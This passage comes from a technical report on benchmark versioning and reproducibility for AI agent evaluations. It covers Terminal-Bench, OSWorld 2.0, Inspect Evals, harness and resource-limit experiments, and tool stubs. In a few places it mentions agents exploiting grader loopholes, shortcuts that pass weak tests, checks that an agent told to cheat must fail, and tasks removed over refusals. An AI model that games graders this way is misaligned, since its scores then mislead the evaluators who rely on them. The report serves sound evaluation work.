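The version label can also differ between results that are still comparable, because Inspect Evals raises the versions of all tasks in an evaluation together. For example, FORTRESS has one task with adversarial requests and another with benign ones, and a correction to either raises the version of both. A different N is therefore a reason to check the changelog for whether the change affected the task being compared.

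### Terminal-Bench and Harbor: a number for each remedy

Terminal-Bench tests agents on work they do through a command line, and Harbor is the software that runs it and stores the results. Terminal-Bench's *Versioning* describes an earlier scheme with three-part numbers, x.y.z, in which x.y named a branch of the code repository and each later correction to that branch raised z. With version 4.0, Terminal-Bench gave each number a practical meaning:

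| Number raised | What happens to old runs | Typical changes |
|---|---|---|
| x | Rerun the agent | New tasks, prompt fixes, changed data or tools, different time or memory limits |
| y | Regrade the saved output | A grader that was too strict, a loophole in the grader, an adjusted judge model |
| z | Reuse the result | Documentation, an unreliable reference solution, pinning a moving dependency |

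A *moving dependency* is outside software that a task downloads in whatever version is current at the time. *Pinning* it means specifying one version to use from then on.

The release was numbered 4.0 rather than 3.1 because it changed the resources available to agents. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the maintainers chose by following Anthropic's method for testing resource limits. They also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight. They expected the version number to confuse people at first, since a new major version of a benchmark has usually meant a sequel.

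Before the current rule, a release could change scores considerably and still be numbered as a minor update. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reports that version 2.1 fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some tasks had outside dependencies that had changed, some had resource limits too tight for valid solutions, and some had instructions that did not match the tests. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that the update raised some agents' scores by as much as 12 points. Under the current rule, the changes to limits and instructions would have made the release version 3.0.

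Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* applies the three-part version numbers to individual tasks. The benchmark's own version number then reflects the largest change among its tasks. To update a leaderboard, Harbor compares the stored runs with the new version, task by task, to identify which need attention.

Suppose a leaderboard has ten agents, 100 tasks and five runs per task, for a total of 5,000 runs. A new release changes the environment of eight tasks and the grader of 12 others. Harbor would repeat 400 runs, regrade 600 and reuse the other 4,000. The benchmark gets a new major version, although agents have to repeat only 8% of the runs.

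Removing a task also calls for a new version, even if every remaining run is still valid. Terminal-Bench removed eight tasks for version 4.0, two of which were "saturated", meaning that all the latest models solved them in five out of five attempts. Suppose a current agent and an older one each score 50% on 100 tasks, and maintainers then remove two saturated tasks that only the current agent passed. Its score falls to 48 out of 98, or 49%, while the older agent's rises to 50 out of 98, or 51%, so the tie becomes a two-point gap with no new runs. Terminal-Bench removed two other tasks because of refusals, which presumably raises the scores of the models that had refused.

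To record what a run used, Harbor lists each task in a benchmark with a SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from the task's files. Any edit to the files changes the hash, so two runs with the same hash used the same task files. A changed hash doesn't show whether the edit was a spelling correction or a new grader. The version number also reflects a fallible judgment about which changes matter.

MTEB is a benchmark for text-embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It has separate versions for its tasks, datasets, models and code. Even so, *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025) reports that during a large rewrite, the maintainers sometimes released breaking changes to the software under minor or patch version numbers, which confused frequent users.

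The version number also doesn't guarantee that entrants followed that version's rules. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench's maintainers asked the developers of the agent OB-1 to resubmit their scores with the correct time limits. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the developers did, and OB-1 again scored highest.

### OSWorld 2.0: releases that nobody edits

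*OSWorld 2.0*, a benchmark of long office and desktop tasks, uses the third scheme, which treats all changes the same way regardless of importance. Each official release has a *manifest*, a file that lists exactly what belongs to it: the version of the task data, the code for the simulated websites, the code of the benchmark itself, the hashes of the tasks and the machine images for each cloud provider. To correct something, the maintainers publish new labels and a new manifest and leave the old release unchanged. Results are comparable only within one release. The record of each run includes its release, cloud provider, machine image and verification status, so readers can tell an official result from a developer's local test.

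The maintainers had reason to be strict. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that in July 2025 they released a large update to the first OSWorld at the same web addresses. Epoch AI called comparisons over time on that benchmark "of uncertain value" because its task instructions kept changing.

Runs from the same release can still differ in important ways. *OSWorld 2.0* reports results at limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps, all under the release of June 24, 2026. Its agents can also search the open web, which no manifest can keep constant. The manifest also does not list the model that judges open-ended work, for which the paper used Claude Sonnet 4.6.

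The choice of judge model probably has little effect on the average partial score. Model-based checks make up 11.53% of the total score, and in a validation on 20 tasks, four judge models agreed with human markers on 93.6% to 98.6% of the points at stake. Even if the best and worst of these judges never made the same mistake, switching between them would move the partial score by less than one percentage point. The share of tasks completed in full could move more, because one wrongly failed check is enough to fail a task.

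A precise manifest doesn't stop people from mixing releases either. Steel.dev, which collects published scores, ranks OSWorld 2.0 results from the June and August 2026 releases in one table. Some results cover only the tasks that work offline, and the top entry, from Anthropic, used modified tasks and grading. Steel.dev discloses these differences in notes beside each row but doesn't account for them in the ranking.

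### The same five changes under each rule

The airline refund scenario shows where the three schemes disagree. Suppose its maintainers make five separate changes:

- They correct a typo in their own notes, which neither the agent nor the grader reads.
- They make the grader stricter, so that it also checks the payment log for a duplicate refund request.
- They add a database row that gives the customer a second, older booking.
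- They extend the time limit for a run from 10 to 20 minutes.
- They pin the payment stub's date library, which used to be whatever version was newest.

None of the three projects has ruled on these cases, so the table applies the wording of each rule.

| Change | N-X | x.y.z | Release manifest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo in the notes | Same N, so reuse | Raise z and reuse | New release if the notes are part of the tagged files |
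| Stricter grader | Raise N and rerun | Raise y and regrade | New release |
| New database row | Raise N and rerun | Raise x and rerun | New release |
| Longer time limit | Raise N and rerun | Raise x and rerun | New release if the limit is part of the benchmark; otherwise a different setting within the release |
| Pinned dependency | Raise N only if results could change | Raise z and reuse | New release |

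All three schemes separate old from new results after the database change. They nearly agree about the time limit, even though it changes neither the task nor what counts as success. The projects set their rules for different kinds of work, so their agreement is decent evidence that maintainers in general have found that data and limits matter.

The rules differ in how they handle a stricter grader. Both Inspect Evals remedies require running a model again, even though the agent's work would have been the same and only the grading has changed. Terminal-Bench avoids that expense by regrading. The OSWorld 2.0 rule specifies when results stop being comparable but gives no procedure for carrying old results into a new release.

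The rules differ most on the pinned dependency. Terminal-Bench would reuse every old run, OSWorld 2.0 would start a new release, and Inspect Evals would leave the decision to the maintainer.

The location of a typo matters more than its size. If the typo is in the airline policy that the agent reads, correcting it is a prompt change, and all three rules separate results from before and after the correction. A rule based on which files the agent can see is much easier to apply than one based on which words might influence a model, though it may seem excessive for a one-letter fix.

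The new database row raises a different problem, because some agents may never look at it. An agent that searches by booking number would receive the same replies as before, whereas one that lists all of the customer's bookings would now see two. Using the logs to keep the runs in which an agent never listed the bookings, and rerunning only the others, would bias the result. Suppose an agent lists the bookings in half of its runs. If evaluators rerun that half, the agent will skip the list in about half of the reruns. About 75% of the final runs will then have avoided the new row, compared with 50% if every run had been redone. If an agent could have encountered the change in any of its runs on the task, the safe course is to rerun them all.

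### Freeze the benchmark or keep updating it

The rules reflect a wider dispute over how often a benchmark should change. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench argue in *Continuous Benchmarks* that it should change frequently, like other software. A typical task in Terminal-Bench 3.0 has 20 files and 4,000 lines of code, so nobody can tell by looking at it whether it works. New agents also find loopholes, readings of the instructions and valid solutions that the designers did not foresee. Usually, people discover which tasks are broken but don't fix them, and they abandon the benchmark once agents have mastered the rest.

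Their alternative is to release tasks early, check the leaderboard's own runs for faults and publish corrections often. Automated checks are meant to keep the corrections from causing new faults. A reference solution must get full marks, an agent that does nothing must get none, and an agent told to cheat must fail.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental support for updating a benchmark's labels. Its benchmark tests programs that check the claims in AI-written research reports. The researchers asked PhD-level specialists to label claims in their own fields, including some hidden test claims whose correct labels were already known. The specialists labeled only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. A series of AI programs then challenged the labels with evidence, and the experts judged each challenge. After four rounds, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims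 was 90.9%, so freezing the first set of labels would have preserved many errors. Every reported result includes the version of the labels it used.

However, this procedure misses errors that the program shares, because a program challenges only the labels it disagrees with and the auditors review only challenged labels. Suppose ten wrong labels lower program A's score and another ten match A's own mistakes. A challenges the first ten and gains ten points when the auditors correct them, but it also keeps ten points for wrong answers. A rival that makes different mistakes is then scored against labels that A helped to correct. Using several dissimilar programs as challengers would reduce the problem. Terminal-Bench may have a milder form of it, since faults that affect heavily used agents are the most likely to be reported as bugs.

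Chung and colleagues, by contrast, hold that an evaluation framework should above all be reproducible, and therefore stable. *EvEMTBench* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) fixes the tasks, data splits and measures for testing machine learning on power-grid faults, because earlier studies each chose their own conditions and were hard to compare. Even a flawed test is useful if it stays the same, since a broken task that every agent fails lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the gaps between agents.

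That defense doesn't cover every flaw. If a loophole lets one agent pass a task without doing the work, freezing the task preserves that agent's false lead. But frequent updates make agents harder to compare. Suppose a benchmark has a new major version every month and each developer runs its agent once, at launch. After a year, there could be 12 agents with scores on 12 different versions. Partial reruns solve this only if somebody keeps updating the old agents' scores, which takes money and continued access to their models. Grants from several sources, including OpenAI and Anthropic, paid for Terminal-Bench's leaderboard experiments, but most benchmarks probably can't count on such funding.

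A benchmark that relies on live services can change even if nobody edits its files, so it needs maintenance to stay the same. In one early Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to download a YouTube video. YouTube kept changing its protections against automated access, so a solution could work one day and fail the next (Merrill and Shaw, 2025).

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a benchmark can be updated often without changing any version already published. They differ mainly over which version the leaderboard should use. The better choice depends on the comparison. Someone measuring an intervention should freeze the benchmark until both arms have finished. A company choosing among current agents will do better with a repaired version, as long as all the candidates have run on it. To track progress over several years, maintainers can keep one old version working, so that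 a few new agents can be run on both it and the current version to link their scores.

### What partial reuse takes for granted

Rerunning only what has changed makes frequent updates practical, but it relies on assumptions that can fail, the broadest being that an unchanged task shares nothing with the changed ones. In a refund benchmark, 50 scenarios might all call the same payment stub. If the stub is in a shared machine image outside the task folders, an edit to it affects all 50 scenarios without changing any of their hashes. A task's version number covers only the part that its maintainers control. Terminal-Bench points out that a task's thousands of lines of code interact with billions more in the operating system, the isolation software, the service that runs the model and the internet.

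Some agents keep notes from one task to the next, so a change to the first task can affect their work on the second. After a partial update, an agent's score might also combine runs from July with reruns from October, and the company that hosts the model may have changed the model in between.

Maintainers can test the assumption by repeating some of the runs whose stored results they expect to reuse. Suppose they run one agent five times on each of 20 unchanged tasks and compare the results with five stored runs per task. If the variance between repeated runs of a task averages 0.1, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.1/100), or about 4.5 points, so they could detect only a shift of about 9 points or more. Repeating the test with ten agents would reveal an average shift of about 3 points, but could still miss a change that affects only a few of the agents. The check can therefore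 catch a serious fault in the shared environment, but it can't show that reuse is accurate to within a point or two.

Regrading depends on having saved everything the new grader needs. To regrade a run, Harbor requires that the run be complete and have a single step, that the grader work separately from the agent's environment, and that every file the new grader will examine has been copied. A separate grader has access only to the copied files, not to running processes, so it can't check, for example, whether a program the agent started is still running. In the refund scenario, the reset empties the payment log after every run, so nobody can apply the stricter check for duplicate requests to old runs unless a script saved the log first.

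Even a complete record may not be enough for regrading if the agent could see the old grader's results while it was working. Many programming tasks let the agent run tests. Suppose a shortcut passes the old tests and the agent stops there. The shortcut would have failed stricter tests, and the agent might have gone on to write a proper solution. Regrading the saved program records a failure where a rerun might have produced a success.

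Harbor calls a regrade "a predictive feature", an estimate of how the old run would have come out under the new grader. It stores the new verdict separately and leaves the original result unchanged. A leaderboard that uses these regrades should label them as estimates, particularly when the grader change closes a loophole.

A stricter grader can also unfairly fail old runs by requiring something the instructions never mentioned. Fixing this means changing the instructions too, so the agents have to run again.

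The x.y.z rule is least reliable when it lets maintainers reuse results after pinning a dependency, because the dependency may have changed between earlier runs. Suppose the refund scenario's date library changed its time zone handling in March, so that a booking made 23 hours ago now appears to be 25 hours old. Agents that ran in February could refund the customer, while those that ran in April had to refuse. If maintainers pin the library in June, the pinned version can match the February runs or the April runs but not both, so they shouldn't reuse all the old results.

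Snorkel AI lists three kinds of fault among the reasons for Terminal-Bench 2.1, and one of them is changed outside dependencies. After such a change, it is safe to reuse old results if the logs show that every old run had the version of the dependency that the maintainers have now pinned. If the logs don't record the version, the maintainers can rebuild the environment with the dependency as it was on the earliest and latest dates of the old runs, then replay the same tool calls in both. If the replies differ, at least some of the agents need to run again. Matching replies support reusing the old results, but the check covers only the calls that the maintainers replayed.

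An unreliable reference solution needs similar care. Agents never see this solution, so correcting a mistake in it does not affect their scores. But if a sound reference solution passes only nine times in ten because the grader sometimes runs out of time, correct work by agents has probably been failing at a similar rate. In that case, the grader needs fixing and the old runs need regrading. Terminal-Bench's *Run* gives instructions for version 4.1.0. Under the published rule, that number means no agent had to repeat its work, provided the maintainers diagnosed each fault correctly.

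## Experiments on computing resources, harnesses and repeated runs

Version rules depend on maintainers' judgment about which changes affect scores. Experiments can check that judgment by changing one condition at a time, but their results mean little until evaluators know how much scores vary across repeated runs under the same conditions.

### Repeated runs under identical conditions

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much results vary between repeated runs on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in all. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). The two settings were the value recommended for the model and 0, at which the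 model should always choose the most probable token.

A *round* is one attempt at each of the 500 tasks, and many published scores come from a single round. For each combination of model and harness, the best and worst of the ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored from 21.4% to 26.4% with the R2E-Gym harness.

Two rounds picked at random usually differ by less than the best and worst of ten. The standard deviation across rounds was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At 1.5, about one pair of rounds in 20 differs by more than 4 points, and gaps of 2 points are common. A developer who tests an old and a new agent once each could therefore easily measure a 2-point improvement when the new agent is no better. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an evaluator needs about nine rounds per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a real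 2-point difference. A 1-point difference takes 36 rounds, and a 5-point difference takes two.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which token has the highest score. In one task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one run searched a single file, while the other searched a whole directory. The run that searched a single file put its fix in the wrong place and failed, and the other passed.

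Temperature is also a test condition. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, scored 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. The standard deviation was 1 point at both temperatures, so lowering the temperature did not make this test more repeatable.

### Guaranteed memory and the kill limit

Anthropic discovered the effect of computing resources while investigating why its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were also failing because of errors in its computer cluster. The cause was the way the cluster enforced each task's memory and processor specifications.

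Software that runs containers has two separate memory settings. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount it reserves for a container, and the *kill limit* is the amount at which it shuts the container down. If a task specifies 4 GB and the cluster uses that figure for both, a container that needs 4.1 GB for one second is killed, which ends the agent's run. With a kill limit of 12 GB, the run would continue. Anthropic's cluster used one figure for both settings, while the service behind the official leaderboard let containers temporarily exceed the specified amount.

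Agents often cause sudden spikes in memory use. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the resources that programming agents use, recorded changes of up to 2.9 GB within one second. Tool calls, such as running tests or installing packages, accounted for 98.5% of the spikes.

An evaluator may not strictly enforce a published resource limit. *AOS-Bench* (2026), which tests how agents manage changing workloads, sets a memory limit of 8 GB per container but doesn't enforce it, and measured use is sometimes higher. The prompt also states that the agent has four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. If someone changes the allocation without updating the prompt, the agent will plan for the wrong resources.

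Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings to measure their effect. The strictest, 1x, guaranteed each task the resources in its specification and killed the run if it used more. The loosest had no cap. The Claude model, the harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| | 1x | 3x | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs lost to infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Success rate compared with 1x | – | about 2 points higher, within noise (*p* = 0.40) | 6 points higher (*p* < 0.01) |

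Up to about three times the specification, extra resources mostly prevented crashes. This had little effect on the score because most of the runs that crashed at 1x would have failed anyway. Above that level, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest must have come from runs that wouldn't have crashed but went better with more resources. Anthropic attributes this to agents being able to install large packages, start expensive processes and run test suites that need a lot of memory.

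The total rise of 6 points is good evidence that resources matter on this benchmark. The evidence that the change begins near 3x is weaker, because a *p*-value of 0.40 doesn't show that the first 2 points were due to chance. The same problem affects Anthropic's advice that benchmark designers specify both settings and choose them so that scores at the two levels fall within noise of each other. Scores pass that test more easily in a small, noisy experiment than in a large one, so designers should decide in advance the largest difference they will count as equal, as for any claim that two scores are equal.

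The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each with up to five times the baseline memory, and the score was 1.54 points higher at the top setting than at the baseline. The score rose with each increase in memory, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but repeated runs with the same settings can differ by about as much. Anthropic expected a smaller effect because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources. The size of a resource effect on one benchmark therefore doesn't reliably predict its size on another.

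Evaluators also disagree about how to count runs that end in infrastructure errors. If an agent passes 50 of 100 runs and six others end in such errors, its score is 50% when those six count as failures and 53% when they are dropped. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, drops runs interrupted by outside failures but keeps those in which the agent itself used too much memory. That seems right, since dropping every memory failure would favor agents that use memory carelessly. But evaluators must then judge whether the agent caused each crash, which is hard when the kill limit is tight.

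### The same limit for different agents

Anthropic's clearest example is bn-fit-modify, a Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model. Some models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory, so the same limit doesn't stop them.

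Anthropic saw the same direction of effect in several of its own models, with different magnitudes, and hadn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, supply that evidence. They ran 13 models from four companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under a single harness, with small adaptations for each model family. Each model attempted all 89 tasks five times with the benchmark's memory and time limits and five times without them. These are six of the results:

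| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8% | 73.7% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues summarize the gain as 5 to 10 points, but six of the 13 models gained less than 5. Removing the limits also changed the ranking. GPT-5.3 was about 1 point ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with the limits and more than 2 points behind without them. GPT-5.2 went from 6 points behind GPT-5.2-codex to 1 point ahead. Each score has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, so chance may account for some of these reversals, and the largest gains are probably overstated and the smallest understated. Still, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.9 points, so a single correction is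 unlikely to suit every model.

Most of the extra successes came from a few tasks that repeatedly ran out of time under the limits, such as training a text classifier and building the game Doom for an unusual processor. Gupta and colleagues name five such tasks. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so five tasks that went from always failing to always passing would add 5.6 points, the same as the average gain over the 13 models. Time clearly mattered, but the experiment removed the time and memory limits together, so their effects can't be separated.

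A time limit also makes the score depend on the speed of services outside the container. If the servers running the model take twice as long to answer, the agent gets fewer steps before time runs out. Gupta and colleagues add that tasks running on the same machine share its network connection, which slows the downloads that nearly every task needs. Anthropic noticed pass rates varying with the time of day, probably because of traffic on its servers, but didn't measure this formally. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that its Terminal-Bench runs used a faster class of service and at most four agents per server. Few papers give such details, and this one didn't measure how much the faster service helped. Terminal-Bench 4.0's limit of eight hours per task should reduce the effect of slow service.

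### Changing only the harness

In experiments, changing the harness has shifted scores by anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 30 points. One of the largest shifts is in data from Bjarnason and colleagues. The model Devstral-2 scored 63.5% under nano-agent, a minimal harness the researchers wrote, but 34.9% under R2E-Gym. DeepSWE-preview, which its developers had trained with R2E-Gym, scored 31.4% under nano-agent and 34.4% under R2E-Gym. Devstral-2's lead was therefore 32 points under nano-agent but only half a point under R2E-Gym. Each score is an average of ten rounds, so chance can't explain the change.

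Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller gaps in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, which compared three widely used harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. They ran two models under each harness on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a larger benchmark related to Terminal-Bench, with one attempt per task and a 15-minute limit. They gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt.

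| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% |

The largest gap between harnesses, 8 points with MiniMax M2.5, amounts to four tasks and has a 95% interval of 0 to 18 points. Even the count of four is a little uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of failures lists one or two fewer successes than the pass rates imply for four of the six pairs of model and harness. Goose and OpenHands-SDK had to stop after 40 turns, while OpenCode had only the time limit. That difference is reasonable in a comparison of finished products, but it makes it harder to tell which feature of a harness caused a difference in results.

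The harnesses differed far more in token use. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although part of that gap may come from differences in how they count tokens. A benchmark that limited tokens instead of time could therefore have ranked the harnesses quite differently.

With one attempt per task, an experiment cannot show whether changing the harness moved the score more than a second attempt would have. To measure this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models on SWE-bench Verified under Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool, and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

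No harness was best overall. Four of the models attempted the remaining 445 tasks that could be scored. On these tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. But the differences were large for some pairings of harness and model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two, probably because of a limit on the length of one model response. When a response hits that limit, Claude Code prompts the model to continue and OpenCode doesn't. Of OpenCode's runs with this model, 34 ended at the limit, and 33 of those failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent over two rounds.

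Liu and Han also show that results from a single round can be misleading, even on a large set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses were within 0.2 points of one another in the first round. In the second round, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both rounds, the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

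This is the best-controlled harness experiment, and it makes a large general advantage for any of these three products unlikely. It is consistent with the 29-point drop for Devstral-2, because Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent are mature products that many people use with many models, while R2E-Gym is a research harness that may suit Devstral-2 badly. Liu and Han cite a related case in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. Some reported harness effects may therefore come from connection problems that a developer could fix.

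Other reported effects on SWE-bench Verified fall between these extremes. The largest differences Epoch AI found from switching the harness were 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, so a typical switch would change the score less. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important part of a benchmark's setup and the execution environment only moderately important.

An earlier Epoch AI report, Brand and Denain's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025), put the effect of a good harness at up to 20%, but not all the comparisons behind that figure were controlled. DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch AI's tools, while its developer reported 57.6% with another harness. Because different organizations ran the two tests, other conditions may have differed too. Brand and Denain also saw some models fail tasks because they couldn't call the tools correctly, which helps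 explain why a harness can matter so much to an older or weaker model.

Public leaderboards show gaps of a similar size. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Claude Code and 76.4% with a harness called Meta-Harness. These are separate submissions, so the 18-point gap is weaker evidence of a harness effect than a smaller gap in a controlled experiment would be.

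According to the change log on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI replaced its harness, environments and token limits in a February 2026 update, and scores rose significantly. It raised the version number to 2.0.0, retested key models and removed older results from its default graph. These steps keep comparisons between models sound, but nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the harness because all three changed at once.

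Nearly all these experiments concern programming. An exception, *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), tested whether four models followed banking conduct rules under five harnesses, with 156 cases for each pairing of model and harness. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, was correct in 93.6% of cases under a harness with a reviewing step, the best of the four models, and in 82.1% under a harness where it had to search for the policy, the worst of the four. Another model showed no detectable harness effect. The test of whether harness effects differ between models gave a *p*-value of 0.07, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

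Agreement between model rankings under different harnesses also varies by benchmark. In the data from Hardy and colleagues, it was highest on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research (0.85 out of 1), and lowest on OnlineMind2Web, where they use websites (0.15). The second estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from nearly 0 to 0.58. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a result about harnesses in programming also holds for web browsing.

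It is also unclear whether harnesses matter less to stronger models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models under seven harnesses on 274 tasks. Stronger models' results varied less across harnesses when the pass mark was lenient (correlation of −0.73), but this pattern disappeared when only full marks counted (+0.16).

### Operating systems, file paths and other surroundings

The evidence on operating systems is weaker. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) describes giving four models the same programming requests on Linux and Windows. Several chose Microsoft's .NET platform on Windows and Python or Node.js on Linux. Microsoft also says that models write better commands for the Unix shells on Linux and macOS than for PowerShell on Windows. Microsoft reports no scores, sample sizes or repeated runs, so its judgment that the operating system and harness cause the widest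 variation is a practitioner's impression.

The individual cases are still useful because they reveal conditions that few people would think to record. In one test of whether agents prefer Microsoft's Azure cloud service, the computer's user name was "azureuser", which appeared in every file path. The agent chose Azure, but Microsoft couldn't tell whether this was the agent's own preference. Microsoft also saw agents leave out security features when the project folder had a name such as "poc", short for proof of concept. Another hidden condition is whether the machine has a language server, a program that reports coding errors as the agent writes. A developer's computer usually has one, but a bare test container may not.

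These effects should be strongest when the instructions leave a choice open. An agent repairing an existing Python project can't switch to .NET, but an agent asked to "build a REST API" can use it. An evaluator could test this with little extra work by running the same scenarios under a neutral user name and a suggestive one, several times each.

### Should readers distrust leads below 3 points?

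Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard leads of less than 3 points until evaluators have documented and matched the configurations. It reasons that ordinary statistical intervals already span 1 to 2 points, and that moderate differences in computing resources added just under 2 points on top of that on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

The 3-point threshold is a sound warning about small leads, but it is too low for many comparisons. Gupta and colleagues made five attempts at each of 89 tasks, and their intervals were still about 4 points either way, so a 4-point lead between two of their models could be chance. On SWE-bench Verified, two single rounds of an unchanged agent can differ by 4 points. The error can be larger when configurations don't match. It reached 6 points in Anthropic's own experiment, about 12 for GPT-5.2 when the time limit was also removed, and 29 for Devstral-2 under a different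 harness. A 5-point lead between unmatched configurations therefore deserves skepticism too.

GPT-5.3 was ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with the limits but behind it without them, so readers need to know which limits applied even when the configurations match.

A 3-point threshold, however, is too strict for some comparisons. In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) leaderboard listed Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0% and six other models between 95.0% and 96.4%, all run with mini-SWE-agent. No future model can beat 97.0% by more than 3 points. Opus 5's 2-point lead over the seventh model, Claude Fable 5, is ten tasks out of 500, or 15 failures against 25. If Fable 5 failed the same 15 tasks as Opus 5 and ten more, a paired test would show that chance alone produces a difference this large about 1 time in 500. If the two models failed entirely different tasks, the figure would be about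 1 in 6. Whether the 2-point lead is convincing therefore depends on the task-by-task results.

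## Experiments on tools, simulated users and live services

An agent chooses each step based partly on the replies it gets. Two agents with the same memory limit and harness can therefore face different tests if a search tool returns different pages or the simulated customer answers differently.

An evaluator can supply a tool's replies in four ways. The agent can call the live service. A recorded stub returns a reply saved from an earlier call. A coded stub is a program that computes its reply from the scenario's data, as τ-bench's airline tools do. A generated stub is a language model that reads the tool's documentation and writes a plausible reply.

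| Source of the reply | What to fix or record | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Live service | Dates of the runs, account, region and language, blocked sites | Content changes, or the service refuses the request |
| Recorded stub | The recordings, the rule for matching a call to one, the reply when nothing matches | A valid call gets an error because nobody recorded it |
| Coded stub | Code, starting data, error messages, clock, random seed | The code rejects calls that the real service accepts |
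| Generated stub | Model version, prompt, examples, temperature | Replies contradict the real service or one another |

Every stub also needs a fixed delay, since one that answers instantly lets an agent take more steps before a time limit.

A coded stub's accuracy is limited by what its developer knows about the real tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared stubs with 14 real tools from the workplace software Lark, using 50 recorded interactions. Stubs based on documentation alone often rejected valid but complex inputs, and they returned generic messages where the real server gives specific error codes. Without those codes, an agent may get stuck on an error it could have recovered from.

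Generated stubs can be fairly accurate on single calls. In *SynthTools* (2025), a model's replies matched those of coded tools in 151 of 161 calls. Most mismatches came from the order of checks, such as whether the tool verifies the login before or after the parameters. If mismatches were independent, just under half of 12-call runs would have none at that rate. Ordinary runs may do better, because the test deliberately included calls that should fail.

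### Valid questions that nobody recorded

Suppose the recordings for the refund scenario come from an agent that always looked up bookings by number. A second agent asks for the customer's email address and searches with that. The real system would find the booking, but the stub has no recording of that search and returns an error. The agent then tells the customer that it can't find the booking, and fails the scenario.

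Recorded replies can also be wrong when the correct reply changes during a run. An agent looks up a booking with the same call before and after cancelling it, so a stub that matches only on the call will still show the booking as active after the cancellation. The agent may then cancel it again.

In *Firefly*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded calls to 993 real tools and used the recordings to train and test a small model. Of 124,765 test calls, 33.1% matched a recording exactly and 18.4% were close enough for a model to return a recorded reply. The stub generated a reply from similar recordings for another 13.8% and returned an error for the remaining 34.7%.

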